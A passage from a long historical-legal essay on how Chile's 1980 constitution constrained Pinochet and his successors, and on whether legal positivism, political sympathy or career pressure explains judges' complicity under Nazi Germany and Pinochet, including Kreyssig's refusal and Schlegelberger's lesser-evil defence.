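The most important example came in September 1985, when the Constitutional Court reviewed a bill on the tribunal that supervises elections. Under one reading of the transitory provisions, the tribunal would have started work only with the first congressional elections, after the plebiscite on Pinochet. The Court held that the tribunal had to supervise the plebiscite too. Further laws restored voter registers and legal parties, and by 1988 the opposition could put its own agents in polling stations to watch the count.

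On 5 October 1988 about 56 per cent of voters rejected Pinochet. According to Rinke and Kressel, he accepted the result only after learning that the other members of the junta would not help him overturn it.

Barros has unusually strong evidence in the verbatim minutes of the junta's meetings, which a retired officer lent him a few volumes at a time. Like most scholars, he first thought that Pinochet ruled alone, but he changed his mind as he read the regime's records. He writes that before the constitution, nothing checked the junta when its members agreed, and the courts failed to protect people from the repression.

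Rinke and Kressel object that Chile remained at Pinochet's mercy in the 1980s. He met the protests that followed the 1982 economic crisis with extreme police violence, some of his followers urged him to revoke the constitution, and his regime used intimidation and even murder to prevent a "no" vote in 1988. This shows that the constitution did not protect Chileans from violence, but it does not refute Barros's narrower claim that Pinochet needed the other commanders' agreement to escape the result of the vote. They refused in 1988, as Barros's theory predicts.

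The outcome also depended on the commanders preferring a lawful defeat to a second coup, and on opposition parties persuading frightened people to register and vote. The drafters deserve some credit for creating a court with real powers, but less for the defeat itself, because the plebiscite offered a single candidate chosen by the commanders, and the Court's judges made the 1985 ruling.

### Whether it was designed to bind elected governments

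Critics of the constitution focus less on whether it restrained Pinochet than on how it restrained his successors. Some of their best evidence comes from Guzmán himself, who argued in a 1979 essay in the magazine *Realidad* that institutions should leave so little room for manoeuvre that even his opponents, if they came to govern, would have to act much as his own side would wish.

In the magazine *Ercilla* in February 1980, Jaime Guzmán accepted classic political rights as part of his model, but he thought that "much more important than these are certain economic and social freedoms", such as the rights to property, to start a business and to manage one's own pension savings (reprinted in Fundación Jaime Guzmán, 2018).

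Guzmán also relied on natural law. According to Castro, he believed that some rights come from human nature and the Creator, so no majority may violate them. Radbruch had used a similar idea against a dictatorship, but Guzmán used it to protect property and private enterprise from later majorities, while working for a dictatorship that was torturing and killing people who had the same natural rights.

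Guzmán's defenders can reply that every constitution restricts majorities. West Germany's 1949 constitution puts some principles beyond amendment, and its drafters had the failure of Weimar in mind, much as Guzmán had Allende's government in mind. Guzmán also opposed hardliners who wanted Pinochet to stay indefinitely and who preferred a parliament of trade and regional bodies to one of competing parties. He argued that suppressing parties meant imposing a single ideology. Castro therefore thinks that calling Guzmán's project simply anti-democratic misses how he understood democracy.

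The comparison with West Germany is only partly convincing. The West German constitution's unamendable principles protect human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, and they leave most economic policy to elections. Chile's constitution made particular economic policies hard to change and gave military officers a role in choosing senators and judges. Barros writes that its designers wanted to contain future civilian politicians. He disagrees with the critics mainly about whether the text also served to keep Pinochet in power.

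The elections of December 1989 showed how the design worked. Patricio Aylwin, the opposition's candidate, easily won the presidency, and his coalition won 22 of the 38 elected Senate seats. But the nine designated senators brought the total to 47, which left the coalition without a majority.

### How the drafters were judged

No member of the Ortúzar Commission is known to have been prosecuted for work on the constitution, and it is hard to see what the charge would have been. The commission decided no cases, so an offence like perversion of law could not have covered its work. The Judges' Trial had convicted ministry lawyers for their part in decrees that sent people to their deaths, but the Chilean constitution ordered no killings. Most of the dictatorship's killings and disappearances took place before 1980, and the secret police committed them outside the law.

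Any trial would also have had to take place under the constitution the defendants had written. Chile's dictatorship ended through the procedure in the constitution's transitory provisions, and the new government took office under the permanent articles. Rinke and Kressel note that Chile and Peru are the only Latin American countries to have kept a dictatorship's constitution in this way.

The opposition had agreed to this concession before 1988. In July 1984 politicians and constitutional lawyers met in Santiago for a seminar, published as *Una salida político constitucional para Chile* (Aylwin, Briones and colleagues, 1985). Aylwin proposed setting aside the dispute over the constitution's legitimacy so that the two sides could discuss how to change it. The speakers included Silva Bascuñán, who had resigned from the drafting commission, and Díez, who had stayed. After Aylwin became president,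 he appointed a truth commission to investigate the dictatorship's crimes, but that commission posed little threat to lawyers who had only drafted the dictatorship's laws.

Several drafters went on to prominent careers. Díez sat in the Senate for twelve years, and Bertelsen became president of the Constitutional Court. Chile's association of judges apologised in 2013 for the courts' conduct under the dictatorship, but the drafters had no professional body that could apologise on their behalf.

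Guzmán never claimed that he had merely applied valid law. He told Illanes that Allende's government, not the armed forces, had destroyed Chilean democracy, leaving a choice between a Marxist dictatorship and an authoritarian military government. He argued that anyone who had wanted the armed forces to intervene then had a duty to help them govern. He was proud of having done so and considered it a democrat's duty. This defence is more candid than that of most Nazi jurists, but it depends entirely on his account of 1973. Even someone who accepts that account might ask why saving democracy required seven years of work on a new constitution and at least another eight years of Pinochet.

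In 1989 Guzmán stood for the Senate in western Santiago. Andrés Zaldívar and Ricardo Lagos, the two candidates of Aylwin's coalition, each won about 31 per cent of the vote, and Guzmán won about 17 per cent. The junta's electoral law gave each district two seats and let a list take both only if it won twice as many votes as its nearest rival, so Guzmán took the second seat and Lagos lost. Guzmán led the party he had founded, the Independent Democratic Union, in opposition to Aylwin. *Persona, sociedad y Estado en Jaime Guzmán*, a sympathetic account, reports that he earned recognition as the opposition's most important politician.

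On 1 April 1991 gunmen from the Manuel Rodríguez Patriotic Front, an armed left-wing group, shot Guzmán dead as he left the Catholic University, where he still taught constitutional law. Courts later convicted two members of the group, but no court examined Guzmán's responsibility for the state he had helped to design.

### Amendments and rejected replacements

After Pinochet's defeat in 1988, the opposition negotiated over the permanent articles before they took full effect. Its demands, recorded in *Reforma de la Constitución Política de la República de Chile de 1980*, included a fully elected Congress, the repeal of Article 8, more civilians on the National Security Council and presidential power to dismiss military commanders.

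The government conceded part of this. The amendments repealed Article 8, raised the number of elected senators from 26 to 38 and ended the military's majority on the council. They kept the nine designated senators and the protection of the commanders. In July 1989 more than 91 per cent of voters approved the package, on a turnout of 93 per cent. This vote was far freer than the 1980 vote, although Chileans could choose only between the amended text and the original.

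Pinochet remained commander of the army until 1998 and then became a senator for life. Major changes came only in 2005, when Lagos, by then president, signed a reform that abolished the designated and lifetime senators, let the president dismiss commanders, and made the National Security Council purely advisory. In 2015 Congress replaced the electoral system that had given Guzmán his seat.

By then the constitution's democratic institutions resembled those of many other countries, but the argument about its origin and its economic model continued. The political scientist Camila Vergara, whose work Rinke and Kressel discuss, argues that the constitution's central purpose was always to shield the free-market model from democratic challenge, and that the reforms did not change that. Her opponents can point to how much changed after 1989. Patricio Navia, another political scientist, thinks Chileans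 should be proud that they built an inclusive democracy on a text with such bad origins.

In October 2019 a rise in metro fares in Santiago set off mass protests, which grew into a demand for a new constitution. A year later 78 per cent of voters chose to replace the 1980 constitution, and most wanted a specially elected convention to write the new text. The convention produced a very progressive draft, which 62 per cent of voters rejected in September 2022. Right-wing parties dominated the elected council that made the second attempt, and about 56 per cent of voters rejected its draft in December 2023.

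Each vote rejected a particular replacement, so neither shows that Chileans approved of the Ortúzar Commission's work. Quevedo thinks the underlying distrust of political institutions has persisted. But the votes weaken the claim that the 1980 constitution survived only because its drafters made it too hard to change, since voters had two chances to replace it by a simple majority.

Meanwhile Congress eased some of the remaining supermajority requirements. In 2022 it lowered the majority needed for constitutional amendments to four sevenths, and in 2023 it lowered the majority needed for organic laws to an absolute majority of members. José Antonio Kast, who began his political career in Guzmán's party, became president in March 2026. As of October 2026, the amended 1980 constitution remained in force.

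## Whether belief in statute law explains what the judges did

In 1946 Radbruch wrote that positivism, with its principle that "a law is a law", had made German lawyers defenceless against arbitrary and criminal statutes. His formula and his leniency towards judges both depend on this historical claim. The claim would partly excuse judges because of their training, and would make teaching lawyers about a higher law a sensible protection against the next dictatorship. If it is false, the excuse loses its main support and the teaching may achieve little.

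Paulson (2019), in *La filosofía del derecho de Gustav Radbruch*, separates two claims that people often conflate. Radbruch's "exoneration thesis" holds that judges trained as positivists lacked the intent to pervert the law. The "causal thesis", which Paulson finds in Fuller, holds that positivism helped to bring about what happened. Fuller wrote that in the 75 years before Hitler positivism had a standing in Germany "such as it enjoyed in no other country" (quoted in Gross). Paulson rejects both claims, but rejecting one doesn't require rejecting the other, since positivism might explain little about the judiciary as a whole and still explain what one particular judge believed.

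### German judges before 1933

Most judges of the Weimar Republic had begun their careers under the emperor, and many disliked the republic. If they had believed in statute law, they would have applied the republic's statutes anyway. Fritz Bauer, a Jewish Social Democrat whom the Nazis had persecuted and who later became a leading prosecutor of Nazi crimes, answered Radbruch in 1968. He thought judges must have known they were doing wrong under Hitler, because under the republic they had often twisted unpopular laws into their opposite.

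The treatment of political murder is good evidence that belief in statute law doesn't fully explain what the judges did. In *Vier Jahre politischer Mord* (1922), the statistician Emil Julius Gumbel counted 354 political murders by the right since the end of the First World War, 326 of them entirely unpunished. He counted 22 by the left, of which only four went unpunished, and for which courts had ten people executed. Gumbel was a committed pacifist, and some of the gap came from police and prosecutors, so his figures don't measure the judges' bias exactly. But the same criminal code applied to both sides, so it can't explain a difference that large.

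Judges also set statutes aside openly when they thought them unjust, so they did not believe that they had to enforce whatever parliament enacted. In November 1923, after inflation had wiped out the value of debts, the Reichsgericht, Germany's highest court, relied on the Civil Code's general requirement of good faith to let a creditor demand more than the face value of a loan, although currency law treated one paper mark as equal to any other. When the government considered forbidding such increases by statute, the association of the court's judges warned that the courts might not apply it. Two years later the Reichsgericht claimed the power to review whether national statutes complied with the constitution.

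*Accommodating Nazi Tyranny?* (Morris, 2016), a study by a lawyer and legal historian, reports that Radbruch worried during the Weimar years that reactionary judges were refusing to apply recent democratic laws. He therefore insisted that judges must apply even statutes they thought unjust, and wanted ideas of justice to guide legislators and citizens instead. His pre-war positivism was thus partly a response to judges who refused to apply statutes.

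### What Nazi lawyers thought of positivism

Nazi legal writers treated positivism as an enemy. Pauer-Studer points out in *Kelsen's Legal Positivism and the Challenge of Nazi Law* that they wanted to unite law with the morality of the national community. The Austrian positivist Hans Kelsen had kept the two strictly apart, and the regime removed him from his chair in Cologne in 1933. Anschütz, the leading positivist among Germany's constitutional lawyers, asked to retire that spring because he could not honestly teach the new state's law. Schmitt, who had attacked positivism for years, joined the party. Radbruch's 1946 essay itself rejects the slogan that law is whatever benefits the people, and that slogan can hardly be reconciled with the principle that a law is a law.

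In January 1936 the party's chief lawyer, Hans Frank, published guidelines requiring judges to interpret all law in the light of the Nazi worldview, as expressed in the party programme and Hitler's statements. Judges were not to apply statutes from before 1933 if the result would offend "healthy popular feeling", but they had no right to review decisions that Hitler had issued as laws or decrees. They thus had to obey new law strictly and treat old law very freely, which makes sense as loyalty to a ruler but not as respect for statutes.

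Courts did much the same. They ignored the word "publicly" in the statute on undermining morale, as Fuller and the Federal Court of Justice both noticed. In December 1936 the Reichsgericht ruled that the law forbidding sexual intercourse between Jews and other Germans also covered other sexual acts, which widened a criminal statute beyond its ordinary meaning to serve its racial purpose. The legal historian Bernd Rüthers called his 1968 study of private law under the Nazis *Die unbegrenzte Auslegung*, "unlimited interpretation". Borowski (2021) finds Radbruch's claim unconvincing because the Nazis were willing to apply a statute against its wording whenever that suited them.

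Mertens reached a similar view in *Nazism, Legal Positivism and Radbruch's Thesis on Statutory Injustice* (2003), and Morris says historians of German law have made the point repeatedly. Morris describes judges who kept their posts after the regime purged their Jewish and Social Democratic colleagues. They sympathised with Nazi ideology, approved of the regime's direction and used their discretion accordingly. In his account, they obeyed dictatorial rule and cared much less about statutes.

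### The killings that had no statute

The murder of disabled patients from 1939, known as the T4 programme, is probably the hardest case for Radbruch, because the regime never passed a law permitting it. Hitler had signed only a short secret letter. A judge who believed that only enacted law counted as law had strong grounds to object.

One judge who objected was Lothar Kreyssig, a conservative local judge in Brandenburg and a member of the Confessing Church, the Protestant group that resisted Nazi control of the church. As a guardianship judge he was responsible for patients in mental institutions, and in the summer of 1940 he saw from his files that the authorities were moving and killing his wards. On 8 July he wrote to Gürtner, the justice minister, that this was happening without a statutory basis or any orderly procedure. He asked prosecutors in Potsdam to charge Philipp Bouhler, the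 head of Hitler's private chancellery, with murder. In August he ordered seven institutions not to transfer any of his wards without his permission.

Kreyssig argued both from his Christian faith, rejecting the doctrine that law is whatever serves the people, and from the statutes and the powers of his office. Morris observes that the ministry took only the statutory argument seriously. Its state secretary, Roland Freisler, showed him a draft law, presumably to meet his complaint that none existed. Gürtner tried to get him to concede that transfers did not legally need a guardianship judge's approval, and showed him a photocopy of Hitler's letter. When Kreyssig answered that even a proper law could not make injustice just, Gürtner told him that anyone who did not accept Hitler's will as the source of law could not remain a judge.

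Morris concludes that positive law was what a judge could actually use against the state's crimes, and that Kreyssig weakened his position by adding natural law. The second conclusion is harder to support, because a point about transfer permits could hardly have stopped the programme for long, and Kreyssig might never have protested without his faith. His case does show that positivism did not stop a judge from objecting. He was the only one of about 1,400 guardianship judges who did. If the others were positivists, it is hard to explain why they did not object that no law authorised the programme.

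Radbruch misread this episode. In a 1947 newspaper article he cited the justice ministry's letters about the killings as examples of positivists protesting in vain. But Gürtner's letter of July 1940 was part of an attempt to obtain a law that would authorise and regulate the killings. His successor as head of the ministry, Franz Schlegelberger, complained in March 1941 about the difficulties that secrecy caused, and in April he summoned senior judges and prosecutors to warn them against acting on legal objections. Devotion to statutes cannot explain why Schlegelberger also handed Markus Luftglass, an old Jewish man whom a court had sentenced to two and a half years for hoarding eggs, to the Gestapo for execution. He did so because Hitler had demanded Luftglass's death.

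### Why the claim appealed, and what can be said for it

Radbruch had no motive to flatter the regime that had dismissed him. Morris, following the law professor Manfred Walther, thinks that he was criticising his own earlier views and wrongly attributed them to the judges. After his dismissal he lived quietly in Heidelberg, working on a biography, and there is no sign in his letters that he attended or studied trials in those years. Paulson denies that Radbruch had ever been a positivist, and thinks he called himself one after the war for educational reasons, so that he could urge his colleagues to reform while counting himself among the guilty. Kirste still lists him among the German positivists, and Casanova, in *Rethinking Radbruch's Laws That Are Not Right and Right Above the Laws*, accepts the traditional story that Hitler's rule converted him from positivism.

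Former Nazi judges had a simpler reason to like the claim, which let them describe themselves as victims of their education and present their new enthusiasm for natural law as proof that they had overcome it. Morris lists Hermann Weinkauff among the writers who argued this way. Weinkauff was the first president of the Federal Court of Justice and had sat on the Reichsgericht under Hitler. The claim may still be true, though, and parts of it deserve a better defence than his.

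Belief in statute law most plausibly explains why judges accepted the Nazi government in 1933. Positivists such as Anschütz taught that a two-thirds majority could change anything in the constitution, and jurists widely accepted that a successful revolution makes law. A judge with that training had no legal ground for rejecting the new government, whatever he thought of it. The training may have mattered most for officials who disliked the Nazis and needed a reason to stay in their posts. It would then explain why they accepted the regime's authority, but not why they later used that authority so harshly.

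Radbruch could also point to statutes that were wicked as written. The 1941 ordinance against Poles and Jews needed no creative interpretation, and courts applied it in case after case. Even some of the judges' departures from the statutes had a statutory basis. A law of June 1935 told them to punish acts that no criminal statute covered if the basic idea of a statute and popular feeling called for punishment.

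These points support a smaller claim than Radbruch's. Positivist training may have helped some judges to accept the regime and to apply its worst statutes with less discomfort. It doesn't explain why judges imposed death when the statute allowed prison, or the silence over the T4 killings. To establish that this training excused a particular judge, a court would have to look at how he had treated statutes that got in the regime's way.

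### Chile's courts under Pinochet

Chile offers a useful second test because its legal culture did stress the written text. The Civil Code of 1855 forbids judges to disregard the literal meaning of a clear law on the pretext of consulting its spirit. The coup also left the courts almost untouched. The junta closed Congress but kept the Supreme Court, whose members had joined the bench under elected governments, so a dictator's choice of judges can't explain their conduct.

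A detainee or a relative can ask a court for habeas corpus, known in Chile as *amparo*, to have a judge examine whether the detention is lawful. From 1973 to 1983 the churches' legal aid office, which became the Catholic Church's Vicariate of Solidarity in 1976, filed about 5,400 such petitions, and the courts granted ten. The count leaves out other lawyers' petitions, and some detainees were probably held under valid emergency powers, but allowing for both would not plausibly make ten a normal result.

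In February 1991 the truth commission that Aylwin appointed, chaired by the former senator Raúl Rettig, reported that the courts had not followed their own procedural law. Judges were supposed to rule on a petition within 24 hours, but often took weeks or months. They accepted the interior ministry's word that it was not holding someone, and rarely used their power to have the detainee brought before them or to visit the place of detention. In November 1973 the Supreme Court had given up its supervision of the military tribunals that were sentencing people to death, although the 1925 constitution gave it authority over all the country's courts. The commission concluded that the judiciary's attitude had made the violations worse, because it left detainees unprotected and made the security services increasingly confident that nobody would punish them. The Supreme Court angrily rejected the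 report that May.

A literal reading of the law would have required more protection than the judges gave, but one important statute limited that protection. Decree Law 2191 of April 1978 granted an amnesty, with a few exceptions, for crimes committed between the coup and 10 March 1978. It was as valid as the junta's other laws, so a judge who believed in statute law had to apply it. He still had to decide whether he could close a case before finding out what had happened and who was responsible, and Chile's code of criminal procedure seemed to require him to investigate first. Military courts, with the Supreme Court's approval, regularly closed cases at once. When the appeal court judge Carlos Cerda charged about forty people in 1986 over the disappearance of Communist leaders, the Supreme Court told him to apply the amnesty, and suspended him for two months when he resisted.

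Chile has never repealed the amnesty, but within a generation its courts reached opposite results under the same text. From 1998 the Supreme Court began to let such prosecutions go ahead. It relied on the Geneva Conventions, which Chile had ratified in 1950. Judges also reasoned that a disappearance is a kidnapping that continues until the victim is found, so it had not ended by March 1978. Judges could have made these arguments all along.

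### Hilbink's explanation

In *Judges beyond Politics in Democracy and Dictatorship* (2007), the political scientist Lisa Hilbink examined these courts using interviews with judges and rulings from before, during and after the dictatorship. She considered several explanations for the judges' passivity, including fear of the regime, social class, personal politics and positivism, and found each insufficient.

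Her evidence on positivism resembles the German evidence. Before the coup, the higher courts had interpreted the law quite freely to protect property owners against Allende's government, and in 1973 the Supreme Court had publicly accused that government of breaking down the legal order. After the coup, the same judges claimed that the law left them no choice. Fear does not explain the Supreme Court's conduct well, because the court welcomed the new government within days. Its president, Enrique Urrutia, placed the presidential sash on Pinochet in 1974 and complained the next year that habeas corpus petitions were taking up the courts' time.

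Hilbink's own explanation combines how the judiciary was organised with what it taught judges about their role. The Supreme Court graded judges regularly, could remove those with bad grades, and largely controlled who was promoted, so ambitious judges learned to write what their superiors wanted to read. The profession also held that a good judge stays out of politics. In practice, challenging the government over civil liberties counted as political, while deferring to it or protecting property did not. Judges with democratic views could therefore serve a dictatorship without feeling they had taken a side.

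Her account explains better than the others why the courts changed so little when democracy returned in 1990. It explains less well why the Supreme Court justices were deferential in the first place. They had no further promotion to hope for, and the junta had left them in office, so career pressure can't be the reason. Sympathy with the coup is a more natural explanation, and the hierarchy then passed the justices' preferences down to judges who may not have shared them.

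In September 2013, a week before the coup's fortieth anniversary, Chile's national association of judges asked the victims, their relatives and society for forgiveness. It said that the judiciary, and above all the Supreme Court, had failed in its basic duty to protect people from abuse by the state. Two days later the Supreme Court acknowledged serious acts and omissions by the courts of that period, but did not apologise. Neither body blamed the statutes. The association's statement is more striking because it represented mostly younger and lower-ranking judges, whose careers were still decided by the institution they were criticising.

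### How to tell the three causes apart

Belief in statute, political sympathy and career structure can all produce a judge who sides with a dictatorship, but they should leave different traces:

- A judge who believes in statute law applies clear rules that protect detainees as strictly as the rules that condemn them, and enforces laws he dislikes under a democracy too.
- A judge moved by sympathy reads the law generously for one side and narrowly for the other, and does so before the dictatorship as well as under it.
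- A judge worried about his career follows whoever controls promotions, whatever their politics, and changes course when that control passes to someone else.

By this test, belief in statute law explains the judges' conduct poorly in both countries. Sympathy explains it well for the German judges of the 1920s and for Chile's Supreme Court. The effect of career structure is harder to isolate in Germany, because the Nazis dismissed, moved and demoted judges while also changing the statutes and setting up special courts. Morris mentions both the judges' sympathies and the pressure on them but doesn't try to separate their effects.

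Chile comes closer to a controlled comparison. A 1997 constitutional reform required the Senate to approve Supreme Court appointments and reserved five of the 21 seats for lawyers from outside the judicial career. The rulings on the amnesty changed the following year, as the career explanation would predict. But Pinochet left the army command in March 1998 and was arrested in London that October, and the reform also brought in new judges with their own views, so the timing is only suggestive.

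Court records could provide more evidence. Where cases reached judges more or less by chance, researchers could compare the sentences that colleagues in the same court passed under the same statute. In Germany it would also help to know when each judge joined the Nazi Party, since joining before 1933 brought little advantage and suggests conviction, while joining later may show only ambition. If early members sentenced more harshly than late ones, sympathy with the regime mattered. If both groups became harsher shortly before promotions, career ambitions mattered too. Rulings in cases with no political interest would show whether the judges read statutes literally at all.

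The answer matters because, under the West German rule, a judge had to know he was breaking the law to be guilty. That rule could excuse a convinced Nazi as well as a convinced positivist, so discrediting Radbruch's history removes only the positivist's excuse.

The explanation also changes the remedy. Lectures on higher law would have done little to restrain judges who already ignored statutes they disliked, and a judge who sympathised with the regime might have found its racial morality in the higher law too. The useful reforms concern who appoints, grades and promotes judges if careers were the main problem, and who becomes a judge if sympathy with the regime was.

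## Whether jurists could refuse, and whether staying prevented worse

A judge who admits he knew his sentences were wrong can still say that he would have been killed for refusing, or that a worse man would have replaced him. The historical evidence contradicts the first excuse in almost every known case. The second was sometimes true, which makes it harder to answer.

### What a plea of necessity had to show

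The necessity defence that Radbruch called "painful" came from section 54 of the Criminal Code. It excused a crime committed to escape an immediate danger to the life or limb of the offender or a relative, if the offender had not caused the danger and had no other way out of it.

The law might therefore excuse a judge whom Radbruch would still condemn morally, since he expected judges to do justice even if it meant losing their lives.

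Radbruch never asked whether a judge could resign. Section 54, the necessity defence, did not cover a judge who could have retired or moved to civil cases, even if defying the regime from the bench would have been dangerous. Pleading necessity also meant admitting that he had known the sentence was unlawful, whereas West German courts acquitted judges who said they had believed it was lawful. Former Nazi judges therefore had little reason to use this defence.

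### Lothar Kreyssig's refusal and its cost

Lothar Kreyssig's career is the best evidence on the consequences of defying the Nazi regime. As a guardianship judge in 1940, he forbade institutions to hand over his wards to the T4 killers and reported Philipp Bouhler for murder. Hans Petter Graver's *Why Adolf Hitler Spared the Judges* (2018) traces Kreyssig's conflicts with the regime back to 1933.

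That spring Kreyssig drafted a resignation letter listing prosecutors' breaches of elementary legal rules. After a sleepless night he decided not to send it, because he thought leaving would be too simple and would leave the field to people who had been led astray. Soon afterwards the authorities arrested Jews in Chemnitz, where he worked, and the court gave him their cases. He went to the warden to make sure nobody mistreated the prisoners and set his other work aside. He found every complaint against them groundless and released them all.

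Kreyssig also walked out when his court unveiled a portrait of Hitler, and once failed to shout "Heil Hitler" at a formal occasion. The Nazis wanted him dismissed, but the Justice Ministry refused. When he bought a farm and asked for a post near it, the ministry agreed. According to the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Lothar Kreyssig*, disciplinary proceedings began in April 1939 but stopped when the army drafted him.

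After Justice Minister Gürtner told him that he could not remain a judge, Kreyssig wrote that his conscience forbade him to withdraw his orders, and applied to retire on a pension. The authorities opened a criminal investigation but closed it without charging him (Famous Trials' *Dr. Lothar Kreyssig*). Graver dates the pension to March 1942, while the Silent Heroes Memorial Center's *Lothar Kreyssig* dates the retirement to that summer. According to the Center, Kreyssig lived off his farm, where he and his wife Johanna sheltered a woman the regime was persecuting. He died in 1986.

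The memorial centre writes that Kreyssig stood alone among judges and prosecutors, which is nearly right. But in 1940 Ferdinand Eypeltauer, the chief prosecutor in Linz, opened an investigation after a family reported that their son had been murdered at the Hartheim killing centre. T4-Denkmal's *Jurists* reports that he received an order in 1941 to stop. He lived until 1979. Neither man was killed for what he did, but their actions did not stop the killings.

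### What other judges risked

Kreyssig's mild treatment was not unusual. Karl Loewenstein, an émigré lawyer who advised the American occupation authorities, wrote in 1948 that nobody had reported a case of a judge being sent to a concentration camp, or even losing his pension, after resigning. Judges who openly resisted pressure without resigning, he wrote, suffered at worst a transfer, a missed promotion or removal with a pension.

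Graver's evidence supports the same conclusion. The civil service act of 1937 let the government retire officials who no longer supported the Nazi state, but barred it from retiring judges for their rulings. Between 1932 and 1941 the authorities opened only five cases to remove judges, all for conduct off the bench, such as political remarks. That count must leave out the purge of 1933, when the regime expelled Jewish judges and political opponents, so it describes the risk for judges the regime had chosen to keep.

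Two of Graver's examples show what a penalty looked like in practice:

- In 1934 Karl Steinmetz ruled for a Jewish butcher whose knives two SA men had confiscated. The ministry asked him to take back the decision. He refused, and it moved him to a court 200 kilometres from his home.
- In November 1941 Willi Seidel ruled for 500 Berlin Jews whom the food office had fined for requesting a special coffee ration. He called the office's legal view "fabricated". The ministry reprimanded him, the party expelled him, and he had to move to civil cases, which cost him his exemption from military service. The army called him up, but he survived and later became president of a Berlin district court.

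Being drafted in the middle of the war was a serious danger, but millions of other men faced it too. The regime did execute some jurists, among them Hans von Dohnanyi, a former Justice Ministry official, and the military judge Karl Sack, both in April 1945, but for plotting against Hitler, not for their rulings. Judges in occupied countries were less safe than German ones. The Germans dismissed some in the Netherlands and arrested some in Belgium for ruling against German measures.

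The regime could tolerate the judges who resisted because there were so few of them, and it might have reacted more harshly to hundreds of judges like Kreyssig. Graver thinks wider opposition might equally have restrained it, especially in the early years. Judges also couldn't read the files that historians now use. In April 1942 Hitler publicly threatened to remove judges who did not understand the demands of the hour, and a senior ministry official later called the effect "absolutely crushing". The next month Hitler privately told party leaders to leave the courts alone, but most judges had no way of knowing this.

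A judge's honest fear deserves some weight. But Loewenstein noted that judges knew of colleagues who had left the bench unharmed, and talked about them. Nobody knows what would have happened to a judge who declared the 1941 ordinance against Poles and Jews void in open court. Even if he would have been killed, a necessity defence would fail, because he could have left the bench before he had to choose.

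### The moderate judges and the zealous ones

The American tribunal in the Judges' Trial concluded that the Nazi system had forced judges into one of two categories, according to the judgment excerpted in Famous Trials' *United States of America v. Alstötter et al*. Some still judged with a measure of independence and moderation. Higher authorities set aside their judgments through special procedures, the Gestapo often seized the people they had sentenced once the prison term was over, and the judges themselves were threatened, criticized and sometimes removed. The others enforced the party's will so severely that officials rarely needed to interfere.

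Oswald Rothaug, who presided over the special court in Nuremberg, belonged to the zealous group. When an investigating judge was inclined to release Leo Katzenberger, an elderly Jewish merchant accused of a sexual relationship with a German woman, Rothaug had the case transferred to his own court. Before the trial he announced that Katzenberger would be beheaded, and he then stretched a wartime decree to make the death penalty possible. Judges like him can't plead pressure, because they went further than anyone demanded.

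The division is too simple, however. Most judges were neither brave nor fanatical, and did routine work to the regime's satisfaction. The tribunal cited Hermann Cuhorst as an example of a moderate judge, even though he had presided over the special court in Stuttgart, which was notorious for its death sentences.

The lesser-evil defence also partly depends on whether judges who stayed on to be lenient achieved anything. In 1938 a special court in Berlin only fined Martin Niemöller, a leader of the Confessing Church, but the Gestapo kept him in concentration camps until the end of the war. Leniency sometimes worked, though. In 1936 an appeal court in Cologne released four monks whom the regime was persecuting on charges of homosexuality, and it exposed the Gestapo's torture of prisoners and intimidation of witnesses. Other courts followed, and Hitler called off the campaign because he feared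 reactions abroad.

### Schlegelberger's defence and the tribunal's answer

Franz Schlegelberger was the most senior defendant to argue that he had stayed in office to prevent worse. He had been the ministry's highest civil servant since 1931 and ran it from Gürtner's death in January 1941 until August 1942. He argued that Heinrich Himmler, head of the SS and the police, was trying to take over criminal justice, and that a worse man would have replaced him if he had resigned.

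The tribunal accepted most of these facts. It agreed that the police were attacking the justice system, and it found "much truth" in the prediction about a successor. Schlegelberger's successor, Otto Thierack, wrote in October 1942 that he would hand criminal proceedings against Poles, Russians, Jews and Gypsies to Himmler, because the courts could contribute little to exterminating these groups. According to Karl Engert, a former ministry official, the ministry assigned about 12,000 prisoners for transfer to the Gestapo.

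The tribunal still rejected the excuse and sentenced Schlegelberger, whose draft was the basis for the 1941 ordinance, to life in prison.

The ministry had kept its place by doing the regime's work. Schlegelberger told Hitler he would personally act against sentences Hitler disliked, and he had Markus Luftglass handed over for execution. In March 1942 Hitler telephoned to complain about the prison term given to Ewald Schlitt, a building technician. Schlegelberger had the case reopened, and in early May he reported that a new court had condemned Schlitt to death and that Schlitt had been executed at once. He also cancelled the punishment of Klinzmann, a policeman convicted of beating a suspect. Himmler thanked him and promoted Klinzmann. In that case Schlegelberger protected the police, the danger he was supposed to be holding back, from the courts.

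The tribunal also held that corrupting a judicial system for criminal ends involves an evil "not found in frank atrocities which do not sully judicial robes". Its judgment on Rothaug described how people who might have hoped for a last refuge in the courts found that the courts had joined the terror. By convicting a victim, a court also tells the public that he deserved his punishment, which a secret police killing does not do. These harms count against the lesser-evil defence, because they make a death by court order a different kind of wrong, not simply a smaller one.

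Several defendants claimed both that they had held Himmler back and that they had not known what his police were doing. The tribunal pointed out that these claims contradict each other, since an official can hardly stay in office to prevent crimes he knows nothing about.

Finally, the tribunal held that Schlegelberger had resigned too late. It asked why the police should not kill tens of thousands if the judiciary could kill thousands. It noted that Hitler had given him 100,000 marks when he left, and concluded that he had sold his scholarship partly for "the vain hope of personal security". Schlegelberger denied resigning. He said that Hitler had released him and that a civil servant could not simply leave, but he admitted that he had been legally free to go before 1939.

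### Blame and prudence

The tribunal's answer is more convincing about Schlegelberger's guilt, which depends on what he knew and did, than about what would have happened without him. Whether an official in his position should stay depends on what he can expect to prevent.

A jurist who pleads the lesser evil has to show, for each wrong, what harm it averted. Handing over Luftglass saved nobody. At most it preserved the ministry's standing with Hitler, and Schlegelberger would have had to show what he used that standing for. He claimed to have protected people with two Jewish grandparents from deportation, but his proposal of April 1942 offered those who could still have children a choice between sterilisation and deportation. The prospect of a worse successor might explain why he stayed in office, but it does not excuse that proposal.

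Schlegelberger's case is better on prudence. A decent official in his place in 1942 could reasonably have feared that leaving would lead to more deaths, and Thierack's record supports that fear. The tribunal suggested that the courts' own killings had made it easier for the police to kill. That is possible, but there is little evidence for it. Hitler was already ordering the police to take prisoners for execution while Gürtner was minister. Gürtner protested, and was told that the courts could not meet the special demands of the war. Afterwards the ministry only received notice of each transfer. There is no evidence that the ministry would have reduced the killing by refusing to cooperate.

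A jurist can therefore be right to stay in his post and still be guilty of particular acts he commits to keep it. He can also resign without blame even if his successor does more harm.

### When staying could be justified

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt thought that staying was self-deception at best, because obedience supports a regime whether or not the official means it to. Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, contrasts her view with that of the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, who analyse complicity in wrongdoing, and asks when choosing the lesser evil can succeed. Arendt's argument is strong for officials who only obey, but it applies less well to someone like Kreyssig, who used his office to free prisoners in 1933 and later refused an order he could not accept.

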